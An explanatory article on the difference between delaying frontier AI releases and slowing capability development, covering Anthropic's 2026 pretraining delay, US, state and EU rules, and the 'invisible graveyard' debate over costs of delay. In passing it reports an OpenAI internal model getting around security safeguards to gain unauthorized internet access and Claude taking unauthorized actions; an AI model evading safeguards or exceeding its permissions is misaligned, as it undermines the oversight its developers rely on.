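# Delaying the release of frontier AI models and slowing the development of their capabilities

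## What it means to delay a release and what it means to slow development

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability that exists at the time. Companies and governments that worry about the dangers of such models can make them arrive later in two ways. A release delay keeps a finished model from the public for a while. A development slowdown limits the training, computing power or research that goes into the next model, so that a given level of ability arrives later even inside the company. People use the word "delay" for both, and much of the argument over AI regulation depends on which one the speaker means.

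On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it was slowing its own development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behavior follows human intentions and values, and to guard the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, against theft. No safety or security incident prompted the decision, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current Claude models stayed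 on sale and that Anthropic had never given a launch date for the next one. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

News outlets differed on whether Anthropic had delayed a model's training or its release. The Associated Press reported a training delay in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which ABC News ran, as did Lotz (2026) in Axios, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), referred to a release in its title but described a postponed training run in its text. Johnson (2026) reported in CyberScoop that the company was pausing the release of its latest model, in *Anthropic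 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

The talk of releases had some basis, because Amodei's essay also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that screen requests for misuse. The headline of Eadicicco (2026), a CNN story titled *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, refers to this pause. Anthropic had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguished the training delay from the release pause, but Johnson's article conflated them and applied the six weeks to the launch. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has yet to pretrain, whereas the release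 pause affected models that were already close to public release.

### The life of a frontier model

Developers start building a model with pretraining, in which it learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They track the result with loss, which measures how well the raw model can compress text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A rule that forbids a company to start a pretraining run, or to start one before it meets some standard, holds up every later stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to one such idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a particular milestone.

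After pretraining, the developer trains the model further, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good attempts. The model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Since its abilities also grow at this stage, a company that postpones pretraining can still improve the models it has. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its computing power on their further training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the six-week postponement set the company's progress back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a modelled delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

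Once a model is built, the company's employees usually put it to useful work before the public can use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. An internally deployed system often runs with fewer safeguards than a public product. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let an internal system read private code, change experiments or launch training runs.

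This stage matters a great deal for the pace of progress because an internal model's work includes research on its successor. Using AI models to build better AI models is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats it as a spectrum. At one end, a model writes code that filters training data, which companies have had models do for years. At the other, a model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which no model can yet do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reported. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

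A waiting period, which some authors call a deployment lag, bars a company for a fixed time from using a new model to build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the period at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Such a rule need not delay public release, because the company could sell the model to anyone on the first day of the period while keeping it out of its own capabilities research.

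Safety tests check whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether it evades instructions, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. This testing is hard to place in the sequence because it overlaps with the stages before and after it, although many descriptions put it between a finished model and its launch. Anthropic kept testing one model after some of its staff had begun to use it, and Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or deploy one internally. The timing of a required test determines what a failure delays. A company that must pass only before launch can keep using the model for research while it fixes the problem, but one that must pass before internal use has to delay that research too.

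A model is publicly released when outsiders can use it, through a chat application or through an interface on which other firms build their products. Release can happen in steps. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI giving models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, alongside pauses in training. A developer can also use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay by members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of Claude Mythos. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not opened it to the public four months later.

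Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by people, firms and institutions after its release. A hospital or a software company has to learn what a new model can do, connect it to its own systems and decide how far to trust it. None of the rules below acts on diffusion directly. A release delay postpones when diffusion can begin for one model, while models already on the market continue to spread.

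### Two clocks

This section distinguishes the time until the public can use a model of a given ability from the time until any such model exists, inside a company or outside. The second marks the movement of the capability frontier, which is the most that any existing AI model can do, whether or not the public can use it.

Let *F*(*t*) be the ability of a company's best internal model on day *t*, and suppose the public gets each model *L* days after the staff do. The best model available to the public on day *t* then has ability *F*(*t* − *L*), and the internal-public gap is *F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − *L*).

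- A release delay of *d* days, with research unaffected, leaves *F*(*t*) alone and gives the public *F*(*t* − *L* − *d*). The gap widens.
- A development slowdown of *s* days gives the staff *F*(*t* − *s*) and the public *F*(*t* − *s* − *L*). Everyone waits, and if progress is steady the gap stays as it was.

Suppose a company's staff normally get each new model 60 days before its customers do. If the company delays each release by 30 days, the staff get the model 90 days before customers. If it instead starts all its work six weeks late, both groups get each model six weeks later than they would have, and the staff are still 60 days ahead.

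A slowdown ordinarily delays releases too. If the later stages keep their usual length, a model whose pretraining starts six weeks late also launches six weeks late, so a journalist who told customers to expect the next Claude later was probably right. But a delayed release sets back the capability frontier only if the delay itself slows development, for instance because the company loses revenue that would have paid for research. The pass-through, *s*/*d*, is the number of days the frontier is set back for each day a release is delayed. If a 30-day hold sets the frontier back three days, the pass-through is 0.1. If the hold doesn't affect research, the pass-through is zero.

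The notation describes a single company, but whichever company is ahead sets the capability frontier. When one laboratory slows down alone, the next level of capability arrives later only if no rival reaches it in the meantime. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz notes that in September OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access.

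### Which clock each rule stops

Most of the law in force applies at release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places more duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a transparency report by the time it launches a frontier model, covering its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. The law sets no waiting period, so the company may launch as soon as the report is ready. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) contains the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*.

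Both state laws cover internal use, but only through reporting requirements. Kwon and Casper describe quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, which companies submit confidentially and without the underlying test data. It is unclear when some duties apply, because they depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" and neither law defines the word. Companies must also report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but these deadlines do not require them to delay a model.

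The European Union's AI Act applies earlier in a model's life, at least on paper. By default, it treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as carrying systemic risk. The provider must then notify the authorities, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it against theft. A Code of Practice details these duties for the companies that sign it and calls for assessing and mitigating risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The Act sets no fixed waiting period, but a company that has not met the Act's requirements cannot properly put its model on the European market.

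The Act's coverage of internal use is less clear. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but its definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. A company that uses a model for its own research could plausibly argue either that the Act covers this use or that it doesn't. Kwon and Casper add that companies must complete the detailed assessments only when they release a system externally, that high-level policy documents are enough for internal systems, and that companies may define for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. The European rules can therefore constrain development in principle, but they constrain release much more.

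How a law defines "deploy" can determine which AI systems its enforcement covers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let regulators ask any covered developer for code, training data and weights. But it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, and Kwon and Casper find that its enforcement would apply only to systems that a company releases. A company could use a model of any ability for its own research without triggering enforcement.

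The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). If a company grants that access while it would have been testing the model anyway, the launch date does not move. If it holds back a model that is otherwise ready, the launch slips by at most the length of the access. In either case, its staff can keep using the model. The administration has refused to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026), so outsiders cannot tell which case is more common.

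The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that the withdrawal may also have interrupted internal use, but not development.

Rules that would slow or halt capability development are so far only proposals or promises companies have made about their own conduct. Besides the waiting period, these rules include a compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a cap of 15% in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A full pause would go furthest. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a government order that would temporarily halt improvements in frontier capabilities, including those of internal models.

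| Rule | Standing in early December 2026 | Where it acts | Does it impose a wait? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Public release | No; it requires a published report by launch | Yes, through confidential risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Public release | No; it requires a published report by launch | Yes, through confidential risk summaries |
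| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 | Whole life in principle, mainly market entry | No fixed period; assessment and safeguards are conditions of market entry | In part; the line between use and exempt research is unclear |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Last weeks before release | Up to 30 days of government access, if the company agrees | No known limit on it |
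| Waiting period | Proposed at 60 to 90 days; Anthropic is trying 14 | Internal deployment | Yes, for use in capabilities research | Yes |
| Compute cap | Proposed | Research and training | No fixed period; research runs slower throughout | Yes, where that use is capabilities research |
| Full pause | Proposed | All work that raises frontier capabilities | Yes, until the government lifts it | Yes, where that use raises capabilities |

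Supporters of the proposals at the bottom of the table do not all want the same thing. Many speak of pacing, which means deliberately keeping frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Amodei used the word in this sense in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower improvement in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

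Opponents of delay often appeal to the "invisible graveyard", meaning the people who die because a beneficial technology came late and whom nobody counts as victims of the delay. Delaying a release could add to these deaths by keeping a finished tool from people who need it now. Slowing development could add to them by postponing tools that do not yet exist.

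## The view that any delay costs lives

The phrase "invisible graveyard" comes from economists who criticize the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company must convince the agency that a new drug is safe and works before selling it in the United States. The agency can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one, and the phrase refers to the people who die because of such delays. Alex Tabarrok, one of these economists, argues in *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that overlooking these deaths biases decisions toward delay.

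Tabarrok and Daniel Klein attribute the bias to which mistakes officials are blamed for. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page of their website FDAReview.org, they imagine a boy who dies from a new drug's side effects. Reporters interview his parents, and the officials who approved the drug risk their careers. If the boy instead dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never hear of the drug and nobody blames the agency. Klein and Tabarrok quote Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, although the average review then took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor found the evidence compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.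 According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress often held hearings to criticize an approval but had never, as far as the agency could find, held one on a failure to approve.

These incentives give officials a reason to wait too long, and in 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious estimate of how much harm the waiting does. Congress had tightened the drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA no longer had a deadline for its decision. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared under the old law, mainly from the size of the prescription market two years earlier. His model predicted 41 a year, but the actual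 average after 1962 was 16, according to Klein and Tabarrok's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*. He also found little evidence that the law had reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs on the market.

Peltzman's main result therefore concerns drugs that never reached the market, which is closer to a slowdown in development than a delay in release. By Seidman's account, he estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year from fewer drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition, while saving $100 million on drugs that did not work. He was more cautious about health, and thought it safest to conclude that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance. The FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of truly important ones had stayed steady. Peltzman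 answered that the agency's judgment of importance was subjective.

### Counting deaths during the wait

Estimates of deaths from delay come mostly from drugs that were available in other countries but not in the United States. The best-known case is beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not allow it for high blood pressure or angina until 1978. The agency first approved a beta-blocker for preventing second heart attacks in 1981, although clinical evidence dated from 1974. The pharmacologist William Wardell, in *More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979), estimated that another beta-blocker, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year.

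That figure assumes that doctors would have used practolol optimally, but they did not use other beta-blockers that way even after approval. UCSF (2000), the medical university in San Francisco, publicized a study projecting that thousands more lives would be saved if doctors gave beta-blockers to nearly all suitable heart attack survivors. The FDA delayed approval because it suspected that some beta-blockers caused tumors, and it asked for long animal studies to find out.

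*Deadly Overcaution*, an article published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute around 1990, has a good answer to the point about slow uptake. Its example is misoprostol, a drug that prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. Such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, and the drug was reportedly 94% effective, so it could have prevented roughly 8,000 to 15,000 deaths during the FDA's nine-and-a-half-month review. The article concedes that many patients would not have taken the drug in its first months, but without the review, the drug would have reached its eventual level of use nine and a half months earlier. Slow uptake therefore postpones the loss of life without reducing it, unless something better replaces the drug first.

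Tabarrok made a cruder count in December 2020, when he told his readers that 14,696 people had died of COVID-19 in the United States since Pfizer applied for emergency authorization of its vaccine, as he recalls in *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021). The vaccine could have saved only some of those who died during the review, since doses were scarce and took weeks to protect anyone.

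### How the argument reached AI

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." In the passage reproduced by TechRadar, he writes that AI can fix many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire", and he calls it a form of murder when people die because an AI that could have saved them was "prevented from existing." His wording suggests he means slower development, and the passage does not mention delaying the release of a finished model. A critic in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. Some people now do call for a pause on general-purpose models, which would affect science and medicine because researchers and doctors use those models.

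In an undated piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), technology policy consultant Brian Williamson objects more narrowly to the European Union's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which he expects to delay the release of products. The delay would apply to particular applications, such as medical tools, and not to frontier models as such. His strongest evidence is that Waymo's driverless cars were 6.7 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that injured someone, but delaying a new general-purpose model would not take those cars off the road. He also cites a finding that an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raises the risk of death by 17%, and a 12-week delay by 26%.

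Joshua Levine's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats both delayed release and slower development as opportunity costs, the benefits given up by choosing one course over another. Levine writes that in the short run, firms spend effort on compliance and produce less, and that in the long run, some products are never made. He objects to rules that would require approval before a company deploys an altered model or puts it to a new use, which would delay release, and he also fears that regulation will stop some technology from emerging at all. He worries most about slower diffusion. He suggests that hasty rules may obstruct "a life-saving therapeutic", but he does not estimate how many people would die.

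In 2026 the argument was used against a proposal specifically about frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the US National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which new models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded with the beta-blocker case, saying that those delays led to thousands of deaths a year. Both the proposal and the response concerned the release of models.

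Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the June order formally rejected such a system. In a July post, the Cato Institute (2026) argues that the government may have created one in practice anyway, because companies had withheld models and re-released them under standards that nobody outside could identify. This complaint, too, is about release. Supporters of regulation also use the drug comparison. Shibu (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, wants an approval system like the FDA's.

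### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

1. New AI models can prevent deaths that older tools cannot.
2. A rule that makes a model arrive later leaves people with the older tools in the meantime.
3. Some of those people die who would have lived with the new model.
4. Nobody traces these deaths to the rule, whereas everyone notices the deaths that a harmful model causes, so regulators tend to choose too much delay.
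5. The delay they choose causes more deaths than it prevents.
6. Regulators should therefore delay AI less than they are inclined to.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that a release delay or a slowdown causes some deaths. They don't establish whether it also saves more people than it kills, which is what the critic in Fortune was asking. Premise 5 is the claim that it doesn't.

Premise 5 has at least some evidence behind it for drugs. Klein and Tabarrok cite a 1985 study by Dale Gieringer, who used drug disasters in countries with looser rules to estimate how many casualties American caution had prevented. His estimate was about 5,000 a decade, or 10,000 at worst, compared with 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost to delay. He warned that the data were uncertain. No one can yet make the same comparison for frontier models, because no country has a long record of releasing them faster and counting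 the harm.

Makers also tend to learn of a harmful drug and withdraw it, because patients fall ill and doctors complain. Klein and Tabarrok therefore consider wrongly withholding a drug the more pernicious error. But a company cannot recall a model once thieves have copied its weights, and many people who favor delay worry most about mistakes that cannot be undone. If they are right about the danger, the record of drug regulation is weak evidence about whether delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

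### A drug under review and a model under review

While the FDA reviews a drug, almost nobody outside a clinical trial can take it, but a company that holds back a new frontier model usually keeps selling the previous one, which is often only slightly weaker. The harm from the delay is then the loss of the extra benefit the new model would have provided. Suppose doctors save 95 lives a day using the old model and would save 100 using the new one. A 30-day delay would lead to 150 more deaths. Treating the new model like a drug with no alternative would put the figure at 3,000.

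Tabarrok accepts this principle for medicines. In *Peltzman Revisited* he writes that delay does less harm when working substitutes exist, and that the FDA is right to give priority to drugs with few alternatives. The agency also cited substitutes when it defended itself against Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973. The head of its Bureau of Drugs said he knew of no significant foreign drug, proven safe and effective, for which Americans lacked a "viable alternative".

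That defense had a weakness. Seidman notes that some patients with asthma or heart failure could not tolerate propranolol, which Americans could get, and might have taken practolol instead. Wardell made the general point that if two drugs each help a different half of patients, together they might help everyone. AI models replace one another more completely than drugs do, because a new general-purpose model can usually do nearly everything the old one did. The drug comparison fits better when a new model can do something valuable that no earlier model could. Users then have no substitute for that task, and they go without the whole benefit while the model is held back.

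People may also turn to something worse while they wait. Mulligan (2021) observes in *Peltzman Revisited*, the paper Tabarrok's post discusses, that before vaccines arrived, Americans relied on measures no drug regulator had tested, such as closing schools and canceling medical appointments. Customers who cannot get a held-back model might likewise choose a rival's product with weaker safeguards. That would add to the harm from the delay, although customers content with the company's existing model would have no need to switch.

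Williamson's 17% describes patients who wait eight weeks longer for an operation, not the effect of a late software launch. A delayed launch harms such a patient only if the hospital would have adopted the software promptly and the software would have brought the operation forward. Williamson himself says the benefit depends on AI lowering costs and improving access. Even if a tool cut the wait for surgery by eight weeks and launched 30 days late, about 30 days' worth of patients would face the longer wait, and later patients would still benefit.

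The best reply in defense of the invisible graveyard argument is that small delays recur with every model and add up. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days and a rule delays each release by 30 days, its customers spend a quarter of their time one model behind. The loss each day may be slight, but it affects a very large number of users and lasts as long as the rule. The argument about misoprostol supports this reply, since slow adoption does not eliminate the loss when every model in the series is late.

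Losses accumulate with each hold, but the delay need not grow. If research continues during the holds, the tenth model reaches the public 30 days late, as the first did, not 300. The delay grows only if each hold also sets back work on the next model. If each 30-day hold set that work back by three days, the eleventh model would be 30 days late before its own hold began. Peltzman's missing drugs are a precedent for this, because a law about what companies could sell reduced what they developed. But drug development took four to six years in the early 1960s and about ten by the end of the 1980s, whereas under the American framework for AI, companies are asked to wait at most 30 days.

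## The view that release rules cost too little time to matter

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the safety rules that American lawmakers have proposed would barely slow AI development. He wrote *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) in response to the worry that regulation will give China the lead in AI, but his estimate also bears on the invisible graveyard. If the rules delay progress by only a few days, few people can die because of the delay.

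Alexander estimated the cost of testing for catastrophic abilities under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. He started with the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do similar work, which he put at $5 million and $15 million. He raised the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected training OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.03% to 0.1% to that cost.

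People who worked at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested an overall figure of 1% of training costs, ten times higher. He expected the next demands to be for outside safety audits and a way to verify the location of chips, which he estimated would add "maybe another 1%".

The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, by his count. If training costs 2% more and budgets stay the same, American companies can afford runs 1/1.02 times as large. The largest model they could train would then be about 9.8 times the size of China's best, instead of ten times.

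Nearly every input is a guess. Alexander estimated the nonprofits' budgets and forecast the price of a model that did not yet exist. The factor of ten is the informal opinion of some unnamed employees, and the second 1% is for laws whose details he said he did not know. The tenfold lead is better supported because it comes from counting chips, though he called that the simplest measure.

### What a training run costs

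GPT-6 Astra has since appeared, and its training probably cost far less than $25 billion. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, it was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. If each GPU cost $5 an hour and the run lasted 100 days, 100,000 of them would cost $1.2 billion. This rough estimate fits the trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI in which the most expensive run up to July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

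On a $1.2 billion run, $25 million of testing adds about 2%, and ten times that amount adds 21%. These percentages don't refute Alexander's estimate, because they compare testing with the final training run alone, and a company also pays for experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's final runs in 2024 at about $500 million, out of roughly $5 billion spent on computing for research and development. The nonprofits' budgets cover a year of testing, so they should be compared with a year of the company's spending.

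Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. $25 million is 0.06% of that yearly total, and $250 million is 0.6%. Some of the money pays for serving customers, but even if only half went to research, $250 million would be 1.25% of the research spending. Alexander's range was a poor guess at the price of one run, but it is a good estimate of what a leading company now spends on computing in a year, so his 1% figure still holds.

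The $25 million may now be too low. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers struggling with fast-rising computing costs and with models whose abilities are getting harder to measure. Even if testing cost four times as much, it would take only 0.25% of Anthropic's yearly total, not counting staff time and delay.

### From a percentage to a number of days

Alexander does not convert his 2% into time, but his claim that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years makes the conversion possible. If a tenfold advantage is worth *T* days, and a rule adds a fraction *c* to the cost of training, the rule shortens the lead by *T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*) days.

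| Added cost of training | US lead in computing power | Days of lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (testing alone) | 9.99 times | Less than 1 |
| 1% (the lab employees' figure) | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 |
| 2% (with the next round of rules) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 |
| 21% ($250 million on a $1.2 billion run) | 8.3 times | 30 to 60 |
| 100% (ten rules at 10% each) | 5 times | 110 to 220 |

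Converting computing power into time at a different rate gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that leading labs may keep increasing the computing power they use for training runs fivefold each year. At that pace, a lab makes up a 2% shortfall in four or five days.

The last row is based on Alexander's own suggestion that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules, which together could change the outcome of a close race. He answered that people who worry about this should worry more about chip exports, since selling China advanced chips could cut the American lead to about twofold. By the same formula, the United States would lose 8 to 17 months.

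All of these figures assume that a rule costs money and that the company responds by training a slightly smaller model on the usual schedule. But a rule could instead make a company launch three weeks late. The company would keep all its chips, so Alexander's measure would still show a tenfold lead. The wait would delay the frontier only if the rule also kept the model out of the company's own research. In that case the delay could be as much as 21 days, which is more than a sixth of the cycle for a company that finishes a new model every 120 days.

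The late launch may also cost more money than the tests. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a day. Launching it three weeks late would cost the company $420 million in sales, compared with $250 million for tests that cost 1% of a $25 billion training run. But if the company doesn't cut its research budget, the delay would barely slow the development of capabilities.

The lab employees did include delay in their 1%, but Alexander does not report how many days they had in mind or what they thought a day was worth. On a $25 billion run, their figure leaves $225 million for everything besides the tests. If each day of delay costs $20 million, 11 days would use up nearly all of that, leaving little for staff or complexity. The 1% is therefore plausible for a law like SB 53, which imposes no wait, but would be too low for a rule that regularly delayed launches by three weeks.

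### Krishnan's reply

The essayist Rohit Krishnan (2025), in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion. He mainly objects that the 1% to 2% figure holds only if a company can keep safety work strictly separate from its other work, which he says no organization can do. People have to consult one another, and this "coordination friction" slows the company down as it tries something, learns from it and tries again. He thinks this speed matters a great deal, especially if AI models will help build their successors.

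Krishnan gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. He says the strain on the business is far greater than 2.5%. He grants that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it, and that Facebook presumably thinks so. He also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI labs want to hire would welcome more compliance work.

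Alexander replied that his factor of ten already allowed for this friction, and that raising the estimate again would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as an insider's view of the extra cost, but he regards friction as a limit on how fast a company can move, whereas Alexander treats it as a tax.

Krishnan is right that a rule can cost little and still slow research. Suppose a research team finishes an experiment every 20 days, and a new rule makes it wait one day for a signature before starting the next. The signature costs almost nothing, but the team now works about 5% more slowly. But Krishnan doesn't show that the laws whose cost Alexander estimated have this effect. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to sign off on each experiment, and most of the extra work should fall on the people preparing the launch report. His objection is stronger against rules on internal deployment, which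 could require approvals in the middle of research. The Facebook example isn't conclusive either, because Krishnan doesn't measure the strain, and much of a legal department's work doesn't slow down products.

Krishnan also points out that the major labs already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring their models. He offers this as a reason to doubt the $25 million figure, but it partly supports Alexander's argument, because a law adds only the cost of work that a company wouldn't otherwise do.

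The rest of the reply is about how much a small slowdown would matter. Krishnan lists five unknowns, including how fast AI will take off, how hard alignment is and how soon China could catch up. With four settings for each, there are 1,024 possible worlds. He had Claude choose sensible probabilities and simulate these worlds, and he does not claim the result is accurate. In some worlds AI improves itself and the race is close, so every month matters and rules that slow American companies are a disaster. In others the American advantage lasts, and even a six-month delay might be fine.

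The argument is a fair warning against assuming that regulation would be harmless in every future. But whether the rules meaningfully slow anyone is one of the questions in Krishnan's decision tree, so the tree cannot be used to answer it. A slowdown of three to six days would be small even in a future where every month matters.

Krishnan's last worry is that regulation tends to expand and is hard to reverse. He cites finance after 2008, aviation after September 11 and the FDA as cases in which sensible rules led to a regulatory apparatus that then grew. Unless a rule is highly specific and its benefit is clear, he would rather not risk an "invisible graveyard", meaning the unseen losses when regulation delays or prevents something useful. Even so, he supports testing models before deployment, protecting whistleblowers and requiring some transparency, and he says that most current proposals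 do not yet seem to do serious damage.

### Heavier rules, and rules on users

Alexander concedes that a time may come when safety rules are strong enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when he expects China to have solved its chip shortage. But he claims that the rules under discussion in 2025 were nowhere near that strong. He doubts that they would slow the United States relative to China at all, because SB 53 presses companies to protect their models from theft. Krishnan answers that the labs already guard their models closely, and that Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stealing them.

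Alexander makes a larger concession about rules on the people who use AI. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess its impact every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A company that trains frontier models can absorb a fixed cost per model, but a small business facing a "constant miasma of fear and bureaucracy" may never adopt AI, and a lead in chips does nothing to make up for that. He thinks China hopes to win by using slightly weaker models in factories and drones while better American ones sit in data centers.

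This may be the most important part of Alexander's essay for the invisible graveyard argument. A rule that deters a hospital from using AI for two years harms its patients far more than a rule that delays one model by three weeks, even though the first has no direct effect on the capability frontier. Laws like Colorado's slow the adoption of AI, and Alexander's 2% figure does not cover them.

### Were the requests really small?

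In June 2026 a US export-control order took two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days. The order required no testing, so Alexander's method, which is based on the price of tests, would have put the cost of this burden near zero. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* and the think tank American Enterprise Institute's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* both conclude that companies now face a licensing system in practice. The Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion.

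The order weakens Alexander's argument as a guide to what AI regulation as a whole will cost, although it did not make SB 53 more expensive and was not among the bills he defended. He had expected the next demands to be audits and chip tracking, at about 1%. He had also suggested that small rules now could prevent heavier ones later, by making a catastrophe and the panic after it less likely. But California's law had already been enacted by June, and the heavier measure came without a catastrophe.

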